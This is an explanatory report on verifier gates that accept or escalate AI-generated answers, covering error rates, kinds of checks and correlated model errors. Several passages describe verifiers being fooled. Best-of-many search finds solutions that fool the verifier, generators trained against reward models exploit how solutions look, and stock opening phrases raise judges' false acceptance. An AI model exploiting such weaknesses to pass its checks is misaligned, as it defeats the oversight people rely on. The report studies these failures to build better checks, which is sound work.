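# Using a verifier model to decide whether an AI answer is accepted or escalated

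## What a verifier gate does and how its errors are counted

A verifier gate is a rule that decides whether a system may use an AI model's answer. One model, the generator, writes the answer. A second model or procedure, the verifier, receives the question and the generator's answer, but not the correct answer, and returns a verdict or a score. The gate uses that output, sometimes with other signals, to accept the answer, reject it, or escalate it by passing it to a stronger model, a more expensive check or a person before anyone uses it. Companies build gates because the checks they trust most, such as an expert's reading or a complete test, are too expensive to run on every answer.

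At the support desk of the Dutch company AFAS, a chatbot drafted replies to customers, and an employee had to check each draft before sending it. AFAS then worked with the University of Groningen on a second AI system that judges the drafts against the company's internal documentation. According to *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* (Fransen, 2026), this could save up to 15,000 working hours a year on yes/no questions and requests for instructions. Wrong drafts are often easier to spot than right ones, because a draft can look correct and still miss a nuance. A gate could discard the clearly wrong drafts, send the ones the verifier judges correct, and leave the doubtful ones to the staff. The main risk is accepting a wrong draft that looks right, because no employee reads a draft after the gate accepts it.

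*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate as a function from the verifier's score to the three actions, usually with one cut-off for rejecting and a higher one for accepting. The more resource-intensive judgement, which this report calls the strong check, counts as the truth by convention. Below, "correct" means that the strong check would pass the answer.

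### From the reject option to answer verifiers

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of letting a machine decline to answer back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections became the standard reference. Chow's rule compares the expected penalty for answering with the penalty for refusing. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a refusal. If a classifier's best label has an 80% chance of being right, the expected penalty for answering is also 0.2, so the classifier should answer only when that chance is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same setup and points out that the decision depends only on which side of 0.8 the probability lies, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

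Chow's solutions assumed that the probability distributions were fully known, which they rarely are. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a learner can achieve from a finite sample. They described any such classifier by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its risk, which is the average loss on those cases. Lowering risk generally reduces coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to deep networks. The user sets a risk level, and the classifier refuses as many cases as needed to stay below it with high probability. Researchers now apply the same approach to language models under the name selective prediction. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train models directly for a better trade-off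 between risk and coverage, and leave the withheld cases to people.

A fixed penalty for refusing assumes that whoever receives the refused cases does equally well on all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result learning to defer. In their illustration, a model is poor at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, but the doctor who would take over is even worse, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Kiyani and colleagues place their gate in this tradition, with the strong check in the doctor's role.

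All of this work is about judging predictions, which are typically labels from a fixed list, and the confidence often comes from the predictor itself. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, separates the predictor from the "rejector", which may use the input alone, use the predictor's output as well, or be merged with the predictor into one model. A verifier gate reads the output, which is free text.

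In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built an early verifier for model-written solutions. They used a generator model to sample 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems, labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model to predict that label. At test time they again sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as they would have expected from making the generator thirty times larger.

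### Picking a winner and gating an answer

Cobbe and colleagues built a verifier that picks the best of several answers, whereas a gate decides whether to accept an answer or escalate it. Ranking always produces a winner, even when all 100 candidates are wrong, so having the top score doesn't tell us how often the top answer is wrong.

A confidence measure can be informative on average and still give some wrong answers high scores, so that a gate accepts them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), who built PriceCheck, a system for combining checks, scored about 2,300 answers to competition mathematics problems with two measures of the generator's own confidence. About 4% of the answers were wrong. Both measures ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but neither gave a cut-off that passed a statistical test for keeping errors among the accepted answers below a stated target,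 even when that target was as loose as 2%.

When Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier to pick the best of many candidate solutions, results improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to the search finding solutions that fool the verifier. A gate that has the generator retry until an answer passes runs a similar risk.

### Four rates and their many names

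Four rates describe a gate, and they differ mainly in what one divides by.

- The true-accept rate, *t*, is the share of correct answers that the gate accepts.
- The false-accept rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the gate accepts.
- Coverage is the share of all answers that the gate accepts without escalation.
- The error among accepted answers is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

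The literature has no standard names for these quantities. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, uses "true-accept rate" and "false-accept rate", as this reference does. For *f*, Kiyani and colleagues write "type-I error", Lee and colleagues write "leak", and Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, write "blind-spot rate". "False-positive rate" is also common. Lee and colleagues call *t* "completeness". The error rate among accepted answers is usually called "selective risk", and one minus that rate is the precision.

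Some papers use familiar terms in unfamiliar ways. In *VeriSimpl* (2026), a system that turns verbal descriptions into optimisation models, "coverage" is the share of correct answers that pass every check, which this report calls *t*. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports a "false-pass rate" that is neither *f* nor the error among accepted answers. In its retail test, an AI agent completed 229 episodes, 137 of them wrongly. The verifier rejected 83 of the wrong episodes and 16 of the 92 correct ones. It therefore passed 54 of the 137 wrong episodes, so *f* is 39%. It passed 130 episodes in total, so the error among accepted answers is 42%. The reported false-pass rate is only 21% because it excludes six of the 54, in which the agent never claimed to have finished, and divides the rest by all 229 episodes. Mistaking the 21% for either of the other figures would understate the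 gate's error by about half.

### A worked example

In this example, a generator produces 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are correct, and the verifier has *t* = 95% and *f* = 30%. For simplicity, the gate escalates every answer it does not accept. The second column below uses the same verifier, with the same *t* and *f*, but only 6,000 answers are correct because the generator is weaker or the questions are harder.

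| | 9,000 correct | 6,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 8,550 | 5,700 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 300 | 1,200 |
| All answers accepted (coverage) | 8,850 (88.5%) | 6,900 (69.0%) |
| **Error among accepted answers** | **3.4%** | **17.4%** |
| Correct answers escalated | 450 | 300 |
| Wrong answers escalated | 700 | 2,800 |
| All answers escalated | 1,150 | 3,100 |

The verifier is no worse in the second column, but wrong answers make up a larger share of what it accepts because it receives four times as many of them and fewer correct ones.

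An *f* of 30% is within the range of published figures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, gives an *f* of 33.6% and a *t* of about 84% for a language-model verifier on the MATH-500 problem set. Lee and colleagues measured an *f* of 9% for a check that solves the problem again and compares results, and 54.5% for asking the generator whether its answer is correct.

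The 3.4% is also close to a figure from practice. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that an expert who did not know the verifier's verdicts reviewed 100 medical claims it had accepted and found five wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second judge had disputed. After correcting for that, the estimated error rate among all 14,274 accepted claims was 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. One of the wrong claims put a threshold for a fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute, where the guideline has 170. None of the five was made up. The review measures the error rate among accepted claims directly, but calculating *f* also requires knowing how many wrong claims the verifier stopped.

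The delivered error is the share of all answers reaching users that are wrong, and it can differ from the error among accepted answers. If the strong check repairs every escalated answer, users receive 300 wrong answers out of 10,000, so the delivered error is 3.0%, compared with 3.4% among accepted answers. In the second column, the corresponding figures are 12.0% and 17.4%. Rajput and colleagues therefore track the generator's raw error, the delivered error and *f* separately. They also count any mistakes in the replacement answers toward the delivered error.

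### The formula behind the table

Write *p* for the share of the generator's answers that are correct. An answer is correct and accepted with probability *pt*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Adding the two gives the coverage, and dividing the second by the sum gives the error:

coverage = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

error among accepted answers = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

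This is Bayes' rule, and Lee and colleagues use it in this form to predict how a gate will behave before they run it. Han prefers the version in odds, which is easier to do in one's head:

odds of being correct after acceptance = odds before × *t*/*f*

The ratio *t*/*f* is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 3.2, whichever generator produced it. Odds of 9 to 1 become 28.5 to 1, an error rate of 3.4% among accepted answers, and odds of 1.5 to 1 become 4.75 to 1, an error rate of 17.4%. If *t* equals *f*, the multiplier is 1 and acceptance doesn't change the odds, however many answers the gate escalates.

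In the first column, the error depends more on *f* than on *t*. Halving *f* lowers the error from 3.4% to 1.7%, while raising *t* from 95% to 100% lowers it only to 3.2%. The main effect of *t* is on the cost of escalation, since 450 of the 1,150 escalated answers were correct and needed no second look.

The formula gives the highest *f* that meets a target error rate. With *t* at 95%, keeping the error among accepted answers to 1% requires an *f* of at most 8.6% when 90% of answers are correct, and at most 1.4% when 60% are. The target also limits coverage, however good the verifier is. If only 6,000 of 10,000 answers are correct and 99% of accepted answers must be correct, the gate can accept at most 6,060. Lee and colleagues credit this limit to Chow.

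### What a promise about *f* leaves open

Some methods come with a guarantee, and it matters which error rate the guarantee covers. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm keeps *f* below a level the user picks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a procedure in which a person questions a model about its claim, and bounds the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model replies. The paper contrasts this with Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, which covers the error rate on the cases answered, averaged over new cases like those in the labelled data.

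A guaranteed limit on *f* does not imply the same limit on the error rate among accepted answers, or vice versa. In the first column of the table, *f* is 30% but only 3.4% of accepted answers are wrong, so a reader who confused the two would greatly overestimate the error among accepted answers. Underestimating it is more dangerous. Suppose a method guarantees that *f* stays at or below 5%, and the questions are so hard that only 1,000 of 10,000 answers are correct. With *t* at 95%, the gate accepts 950 correct answers and up to 450 wrong ones, so nearly a third of accepted answers may be wrong even though the guarantee holds.

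For someone about to act on an accepted answer, the error among accepted answers matters most. *f* is useful because it does not depend on *p*, so in principle one could measure it once and reuse it for different mixes of questions, provided the wrong answers stay equally hard to catch. Often they don't. Rajput and colleagues kept the same verifier (GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024) and changed the generator on school mathematics problems. *f* was 12% for a generator with half a billion parameters and 55% for one with 14 billion, because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler. Han therefore insists on measuring *f* on the generator's own errors, since a verifier can be excellent at catching mistakes from other sources and still share this generator's blind spots.

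The shift is large enough to cancel most of the benefit of a better generator. In the table, going from 6,000 to 9,000 correct answers cut the error from 17.4% to 3.4%, with *f* fixed at 30%. If *f* were instead 12% for the weaker generator and 55% for the stronger one, the values at the two ends of that experiment, the error would fall only from 7.8% to 6.0%.

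## Choosing what kind of check to use

A gate's *t* and *f* depend first on what its verifier does with an answer. The verifier can run the answer, read it, solve the problem again and compare results, or question the generator about it. These checks differ widely in cost, and each tends to miss certain kinds of mistakes.

### Running the answer

A deterministic test applies fixed rules and returns the same pass or fail result every time. For a program, it runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For an answer with citations, it can check whether a cited document exists and whether a quoted sentence appears in it. Running the test takes little compute because no model has to generate text, but someone has to write the test first, and it misses any fault its rules don't cover.

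Those gaps can be large. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems with human-written tests. The model's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. For each passing patch, an AI auditor then searched for an input on which the patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. Patches for only 58.2% of the 500 issues passed this check too. The audit therefore rejected nearly a third of the patches that had passed the tests, although some of the differences may be harmless, since an issue rarely specifies what should happen on every input. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added stronger tests to the same benchmark, which rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests.

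A formal proof covers more than a test because it applies to every input the specification allows. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, about 95% of its patches passed the hidden tests, and almost all of those also passed the proof check. But when the model had to write its own specification, it resolved no more issues than before, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones left out some of the behaviour the issue required, so a program could pass the proof check and still be wrong.

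AI-written tests have a similar weakness. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 software issues, then ran the tests on about 82,600 patches that the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. The tests by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most incorrect patches, 88.6%, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. A gate built on them would have a low *f*, at most 11.4%, but would escalate about half of the correct patches. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones.

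One of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests, for the web server Caddy, shows how both errors arise. It failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix, as a good test should. But it accepted an incorrect patch because it didn't check the order of a list of network addresses, which the official tests do check. It also rejected a correct patch because it required an error message for an empty setting, which neither the issue nor the official tests call for.

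### Reading the answer

Many answers can't be checked by running a test, so a model has to evaluate them. An outcome reward model is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. It takes the question and the solution and returns one score. Cobbe and colleagues built a verifier of this kind in 2021. A process reward model scores each step, and the gate has to combine the scores, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest. Both take little compute to run because they process the solution once and generate no text. The main expense is the labelled training data, especially if people have to label individual steps.

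Reward models can learn to score how a solution looks rather than whether it is correct. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a generator trained to maximize the score from a process reward model lost 43% of its score gain when researchers rephrased its responses. Reward models can also be too strict. The same synthesis mentions one that accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

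A prompted judge is a general language model instructed to say whether the answer is correct. It needs no training and can read any kind of text, but it costs more per answer if it reasons before giving its verdict. It may miss an error inside a fluent argument, and some judges accept text that contains no argument. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols and stock opening phrases raised *f* to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, an older open model, and to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Those judges had a reference answer, which a gate's verifier doesn't have, so the exact rates may not carry over.

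The case for judges rests on the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this for difficult mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and their verdicts matched human annotators' more often than the steps were correct. But a judge that approved every step would match the annotators exactly as often as the steps were correct, so the result shows that the models could find some errors, not how many they caught.

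The verifier's capability matters a great deal. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each mathematics problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a verifier filled in a structured form about each candidate, and a fixed rule picked one. On school mathematics, a plain majority vote was right 88.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.5% when the verifier was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, but fell to 85.1% when the small models checked their own candidates on the same form. Acceptance by the large model multiplied the odds that a candidate was correct by 47.5, compared with only 1.6 for acceptance by the small models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise found that a model scoring its own candidates from 0 to 10 added almost nothing.

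The large model also came from a different family and had training in step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment can't separate those advantages from size. Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how often the large model answers the problems correctly on its own. If it is right more often than the small models plus the verifier, a system would do better to use it as the generator, cost permitting.

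### Working the problem again

In a re-solve, a model solves the problem without seeing the proposed solution, and the two final answers are compared. The result is a match or a mismatch, or a count of matches over several attempts. A persuasive but wrong argument in the proposed solution can't influence the model's answer. The check takes about as much compute as answering the original question. It works best when software can compare the answers, as with numbers, formulas or program outputs.

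Re-solving misses any mistake that the second attempt repeats. On hard entrance-exam problems, Agrawal and colleagues found that even when all four of a small model's attempts agreed, the answer was wrong 46.2% of the time. Re-solving can also reject correct answers for trivial reasons. When Lee and colleagues re-solved school mathematics problems with a fine-tuned model, 41.1% of its attempts contained no final answer that their software could read, and they counted these as mismatches. Instructing the model to put its final answer in a box cut that share to 6.5% and raised *t* from 58.3% to 94.0%, while *f* rose only from 17.8% to 23.3%.

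A backward probe starts from the proposed answer. One model sees the problem and the answer and writes short reasoning that leads from the problem to the answer. A second model sees the problem and that reasoning, continues from there, and gives a final answer. The reasoning should help the second model reach the proposed answer if that answer is right, and is more likely to break down and lead to a different one if it is wrong. The probe takes less compute than solving the whole problem again because the reasoning is short, but it can miss a wrong answer if the first model finds a plausible route to it.

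To test whether these matches were coincidental, Lee and colleagues shuffled the recovered answers between problems. On competition mathematics, the share of answers accepted fell from about 75% to about 1%, so very few of the original matches were coincidental. On multiple-choice questions, it fell only from 41.4% to 23.4%, because two letters often match by chance.

The check that takes the least compute is the generator's own confidence. A system can ask the generator whether its answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "Yes", or it can average the probabilities the generator assigned to the words of its solution. Neither method requires generating new text. Both tend to miss mistakes that the generator makes with high confidence.

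### The same answers, checked in different ways

Lee and colleagues ran several of these checks on the same set of answers. Five generators, all fine-tuned from the same eight-billion-parameter (8B) model, attempted the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. They produced 2,331 readable answers, of which 99 were wrong. The table gives the rates for a single run of each check, along with the odds multiplier *t*/*f*.

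| Check | *t* | *f* | *t*/*f* | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solve, 8B model | 80.2% | 9.0% | 8.9 | 5,384 |
| Re-solve, 1.7B model | 79.5% | 10.6% | 7.5 | 4,801 |
| Backward probe, 8B | 70.1% | 10.8% | 6.5 | 1,034 |
| Backward probe, 4B | 73.1% | 13.8% | 5.3 | 1,034 |
| Backward probe, 1.7B | 63.9% | 12.5% | 5.1 | 1,034 |
| Generator's average log-probability | 61.9% | 30.3% | 2.0 | 0 |
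| Generator asked "is this correct?" | 72.5% | 54.5% | 1.3 | 0 |

Re-solving the problems with the small model was almost as useful as re-solving them with the large one. A small model also needs less compute per token. Lee and colleagues estimated that a re-solve takes 4.0 seconds of processor time with a 1.7B model and 8.2 seconds with an 8B model, while a backward probe with the 8B model takes 1.1 seconds. Asking the generator about its own answer was almost useless, even though the cut-offs for both confidence measures were chosen on these same answers, which inflates their results.

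Judges and reward models return scores, so their *t* and *f* depend on the cut-off. To compare them fairly, Lee and colleagues divided the answers into calibration and test sets in 15 ways. On each test set, they kept each scorer's highest-scoring answers, taking as many as PriceCheck's chosen rule had accepted. This was about 76% of the answers on average, or 10,504 in total over the 15 test sets.

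| Scorer | Wrong answers kept | Share of answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck's chosen rule | 44 | 0.4% |
| Prompted judge, 8B | 60 | 0.6% |
| Process reward model | 97 | 0.9% |
| Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model | 164 | 1.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 195 | 1.9% |
| Generator's average log-probability | 295 | 2.8% |
| Generator asked "is this correct?" | 372 | 3.5% |

The test sets overlap, so the same wrong answer can count several times, which makes the shares more informative than the counts. With no check, about 4.3% of the answers were wrong. PriceCheck's rules mostly relied on having an 8B model re-solve the problem several times, and used about 15,000 tokens per answer on average. Counting matches over three re-solves used slightly more tokens and kept 55 wrong answers. Counting over four used about 21,500 tokens and kept 32.

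The judge did well for the compute it used. It kept only slightly more wrong answers than three re-solves did, even though Lee and colleagues capped each piece of its reasoning at 1,024 tokens. It also beat all three reward models without any training for the task. The researchers had picked its prompt from four candidates by how well each ranked answers, which may have helped it a little.

These results come from one benchmark and from generators that share a base model, and one of those generators also did the 8B re-solving. There were only 99 wrong answers, so an *f* of 9.0% means that about nine were accepted. Many of the 99 came from different generators failing on the same problems, so they carry less information than 99 unrelated mistakes would.

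The ranking of the checks changed on other questions. Lee and colleagues also tested Minerva, a harder set of 272 problems on which 62.5% of the answers were correct. An 8B re-solve matched 43.5% of the wrong answers on Minerva, and a backward probe matched 30.5%. On school mathematics, the re-solve matched 23.3% and the probe 16.3%. Both rates were below 4% on short programs, but the probe accepted 97.4% of correct programs, while regenerating the program accepted only 75.4%. The 8B re-solve beat the 8B probe on *t*/*f* only on MATH-500.

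### Questioning the generator

In a dialogue, the verifier can challenge a doubtful step before it decides. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a version called prover-verifier deliberation. The generator, here called the prover, states its answer, three to five separate claims that support it, and a short argument. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the claim it finds weakest. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the exchange continues for up to 12 rounds. An answer counts as trustworthy only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

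The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. The dialogue took about three model calls per question. The verifier accepted 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were correct, compared with 76.8% of all answers. It accepted 84% of the correct answers (*t*) and 52% of the wrong ones (*f*), or 24 of 46. When the prompt required at least one challenge before acceptance, the dialogue took about six calls per question, *t* fell to 73% and *f* to 33%.

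Sampling Sonnet eight times and accepting only unanimous answers gave a *t* of 79% and an *f* of 36%, so the stricter dialogue did about as well with slightly fewer calls. With so few wrong answers, small differences between these figures mean little. The two methods caught different mistakes, though. All eight samples agreed on 12 wrong answers, and the stricter dialogue withheld eight of them.

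A dialogue works only if the verifier knows enough to ask useful questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, Zhang and colleagues report that the Sonnet and Haiku pair accepted 25.0% of correct initial answers and 32.1% of wrong ones. Accepted answers were therefore slightly less likely to be correct than the others, although the difference could be chance. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, the pair accepted 73.5% of correct initial answers and 36.9% of wrong ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess.

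### What the verifier sees and how much it judges at once

A verifier can catch more wrong answers just by rejecting more answers, even if it is no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. The difference *t* − *f*, which is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, measures how well it tells them apart. The difference is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, such as one that rejects everything.

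Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) used this measure in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* to study how many of an AI agent's planned actions a verifier should judge at once. The verifiers reviewed actions such as refunds and order changes before the agents carried them out. The researchers built pairs of plans that were identical except for one action, which was right in one plan and wrong in the other. They showed the verifier stretches of one, two, three, five or eight actions from each plan, always ending with the action that differed.

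All six verifier models did best when they saw only one or two actions, both in a simulated shop and in a second test environment. In the shop, Llama-3.3-70B caught 76.5% of the bad plans when it saw one action and 97.0% when it saw eight, but its false rejections of good plans rose from 41.9% to 93.5%. Its *t* − *f* was highest at two actions, at 0.60, and fell to 0.04 at eight. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 98.5% of bad plans and rejected 3.2% of good ones when it saw one action, but it rejected every plan when it saw eight.

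Much of the trouble came from missing information. An agent's later actions often depend on earlier lookups, and when the verifier checks a longer stretch before those lookups have run, it can't see their results. When Han and colleagues supplied the results, Llama's false rejections at eight actions fell to 29.0% and its *t* − *f* recovered to 0.49. Adding meaningless text of similar length didn't help. In the second environment, the missing results explained less of the rise in rejections. The shop test had only 31 good plans, so its rates are imprecise, but the second environment had 200 and showed the same advantage for short stretches.

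The verifier's instructions also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Agrawal and colleagues gave their verifier a form that required it to quote the problem and confirm every condition a solution relied on. Across three sets of increasingly hard problems, the share of correct candidates it accepted fell from 86.7% to 60.8% and then to 25.0%, while *f* stayed at or below 5.2%. Acceptance was still good evidence that an answer was correct, but a gate using the form on the hardest set would escalate three quarters of the correct answers. When the same model could reason freely, it gave better final results on all three sets and used fewer tokens.

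Showing the verifier more of the relevant material can help. Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to judge answers, and raising the amount it could read from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens cut the number of wrong answers it kept from 225 to 123. So a verifier should see whatever its judgement depends on, including search results and tool outputs, and judge a small piece at a time. For a long written answer, that suggests checking individual claims along with their sources, though Han and colleagues tested only planned actions.

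### Making the choice

Where a deterministic test exists, a gate should use it first, even if it can check only part of the answer. For example, software can confirm that a quotation appears in its source, so a model only has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. If a model wrote the test, the test's *t* and *f* need to be measured, like any other verifier's.

For the remaining cases, the choice depends largely on whether software can compare two answers. If it can, re-solving has performed best on MATH-500, and a small model may do it nearly as well as a large one. A backward probe uses about a fifth as many tokens and did better than re-solving on school mathematics, Minerva and programs, so it is worth trying alongside re-solving.

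Answers in ordinary prose usually have to be checked by a model that reads them. A prompted judge is a natural first choice, preferably one more capable than the generator. A reward model makes sense when a system handles a large number of similar answers and already has labelled examples, because each check takes so little compute. It should still be used only if it outperforms a prompted judge on the system's own answers. A dialogue suits arguments that break into separate claims, if the verifier knows the subject. The generator's own confidence takes almost no compute to obtain, but it is too weak a signal to justify accepting an answer by itself.

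The ranking of checks changes from one set of questions to another, so the final choice should be tested on labelled answers from the generator that will be used. Lee and colleagues used 100 answers, at least eight of them wrong, and could usually predict within a few percentage points how many answers a combination of checks would accept. With only eight wrong answers, the estimate of *f* is much less precise. If a check accepts one of the eight, the 95% interval for *f* runs from below 1% to above 50%, so most of the labelling effort should go into finding more wrong answers.

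## How often the generator and the verifier make the same mistake

A verifier is least likely to catch a wrong answer that it would also have given. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, two language models with no publicly stated connection, are an extreme case. On one public leaderboard, both models were wrong on about 22% of the multiple-choice questions, and on 99.87% of those they picked the same wrong option. If one model had checked the other's answers by re-solving the questions, it would have accepted nearly all of these mistakes.

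*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Random picking is a low baseline, since test writers include wrong options that are meant to tempt people, but a mistake shared by the generator and the verifier does the same harm whatever its cause.

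When the verifier re-solves the question, *f* is the chance that it also gets the question wrong if the generator did, multiplied by the chance that their wrong answers match. If the verifier fails on half of the questions the generator fails on, and their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, *f* is 30%.

Models also make matching errors outside multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because a surprising event puts every forecaster off in the same direction.

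### Why mistakes coincide

The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is that models learn from overlapping text and developers often build one model from another. Kim and colleagues couldn't see the training data, so they tested probable signs of shared training, such as having the same developer or base architecture. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a common base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, the same company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and a model one standard deviation more accurate matched other models' wrong answers about 5.5 points more often. Accurate models from different companies therefore tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing a verifier from another company prevents only some of them.

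Models also interpret unclear material in similar ways. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic why students had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human experts' final labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. They tended to diagnose a conceptual gap where the experts saw a different problem or too little evidence for any diagnosis. A more capable Gemini model at maximum reasoning effort did no better, at 0.59. The human labels are also uncertain, since the two experts' initial agreement was 0.59. All the models received the same instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have pushed them towards the same interpretations.

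Verifiers may also favour reasoning that resembles their own. In the narrowest form of this, called self-preference, a judge favours answers it wrote itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that the text is easy for the judge to predict. Its review of earlier work also mentions judges that favour models similar to themselves, so the effect may extend beyond a model's own text.

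Some errors are hard to notice regardless of which model made them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can catch. Stronger models make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the solution is internally consistent. Alibaba developed both Qwen models, so similarities between them could explain part of this gap. But nearly all the verifiers, which came from several model families, caught a smaller share of errors as the generators improved.

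Zhou and colleagues also noticed that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves, even when not asked to, and compare their solution with the one they are judging. If the verifier's own solution is wrong, it may reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own working. If the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator, it is likely to accept the wrong answer.

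### Shared failure or lack of skill

If a model verifies its own answers and accepts many wrong ones, it may be biased towards its own mistakes, or it may be bad at judging wrong answers in general. A different verifier of equal skill could help with the bias, but it wouldn't fix the general lack of skill.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from uncertainty about hard questions by swapping answers. A judge first chose between its own wrong or inferior answer and a better one. The researchers then replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model, and the judge chose again. They counted only the extra votes for its own answer as self-preference. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of the vote, only 6.5 percentage points more than it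 gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers no extra votes. Across repeats of four earlier experiments, uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

Self-preference may grow as models improve. In the Qwen2.5 family, on open-ended requests, the smallest model gave its own inferior answers 49.8% of the vote, which is about chance and no more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The 32-billion-parameter model gave its own inferior answers only 22.3%, but that was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. It was a better judge overall, and self-preference accounted for more of its remaining error. Three other models decided which answers were inferior, so their biases may have affected these figures.

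On multiple-choice questions, the swap can misclassify a shared mistake as lack of skill. The other model's wrong answer may be the same option the judge picked, in which case the judge would favour both answers equally. Roytburg and colleagues measured whether judges favour their own text. A gate can fail even if they don't, because a judge can accept another model's answer just because it reaches the same wrong conclusion.

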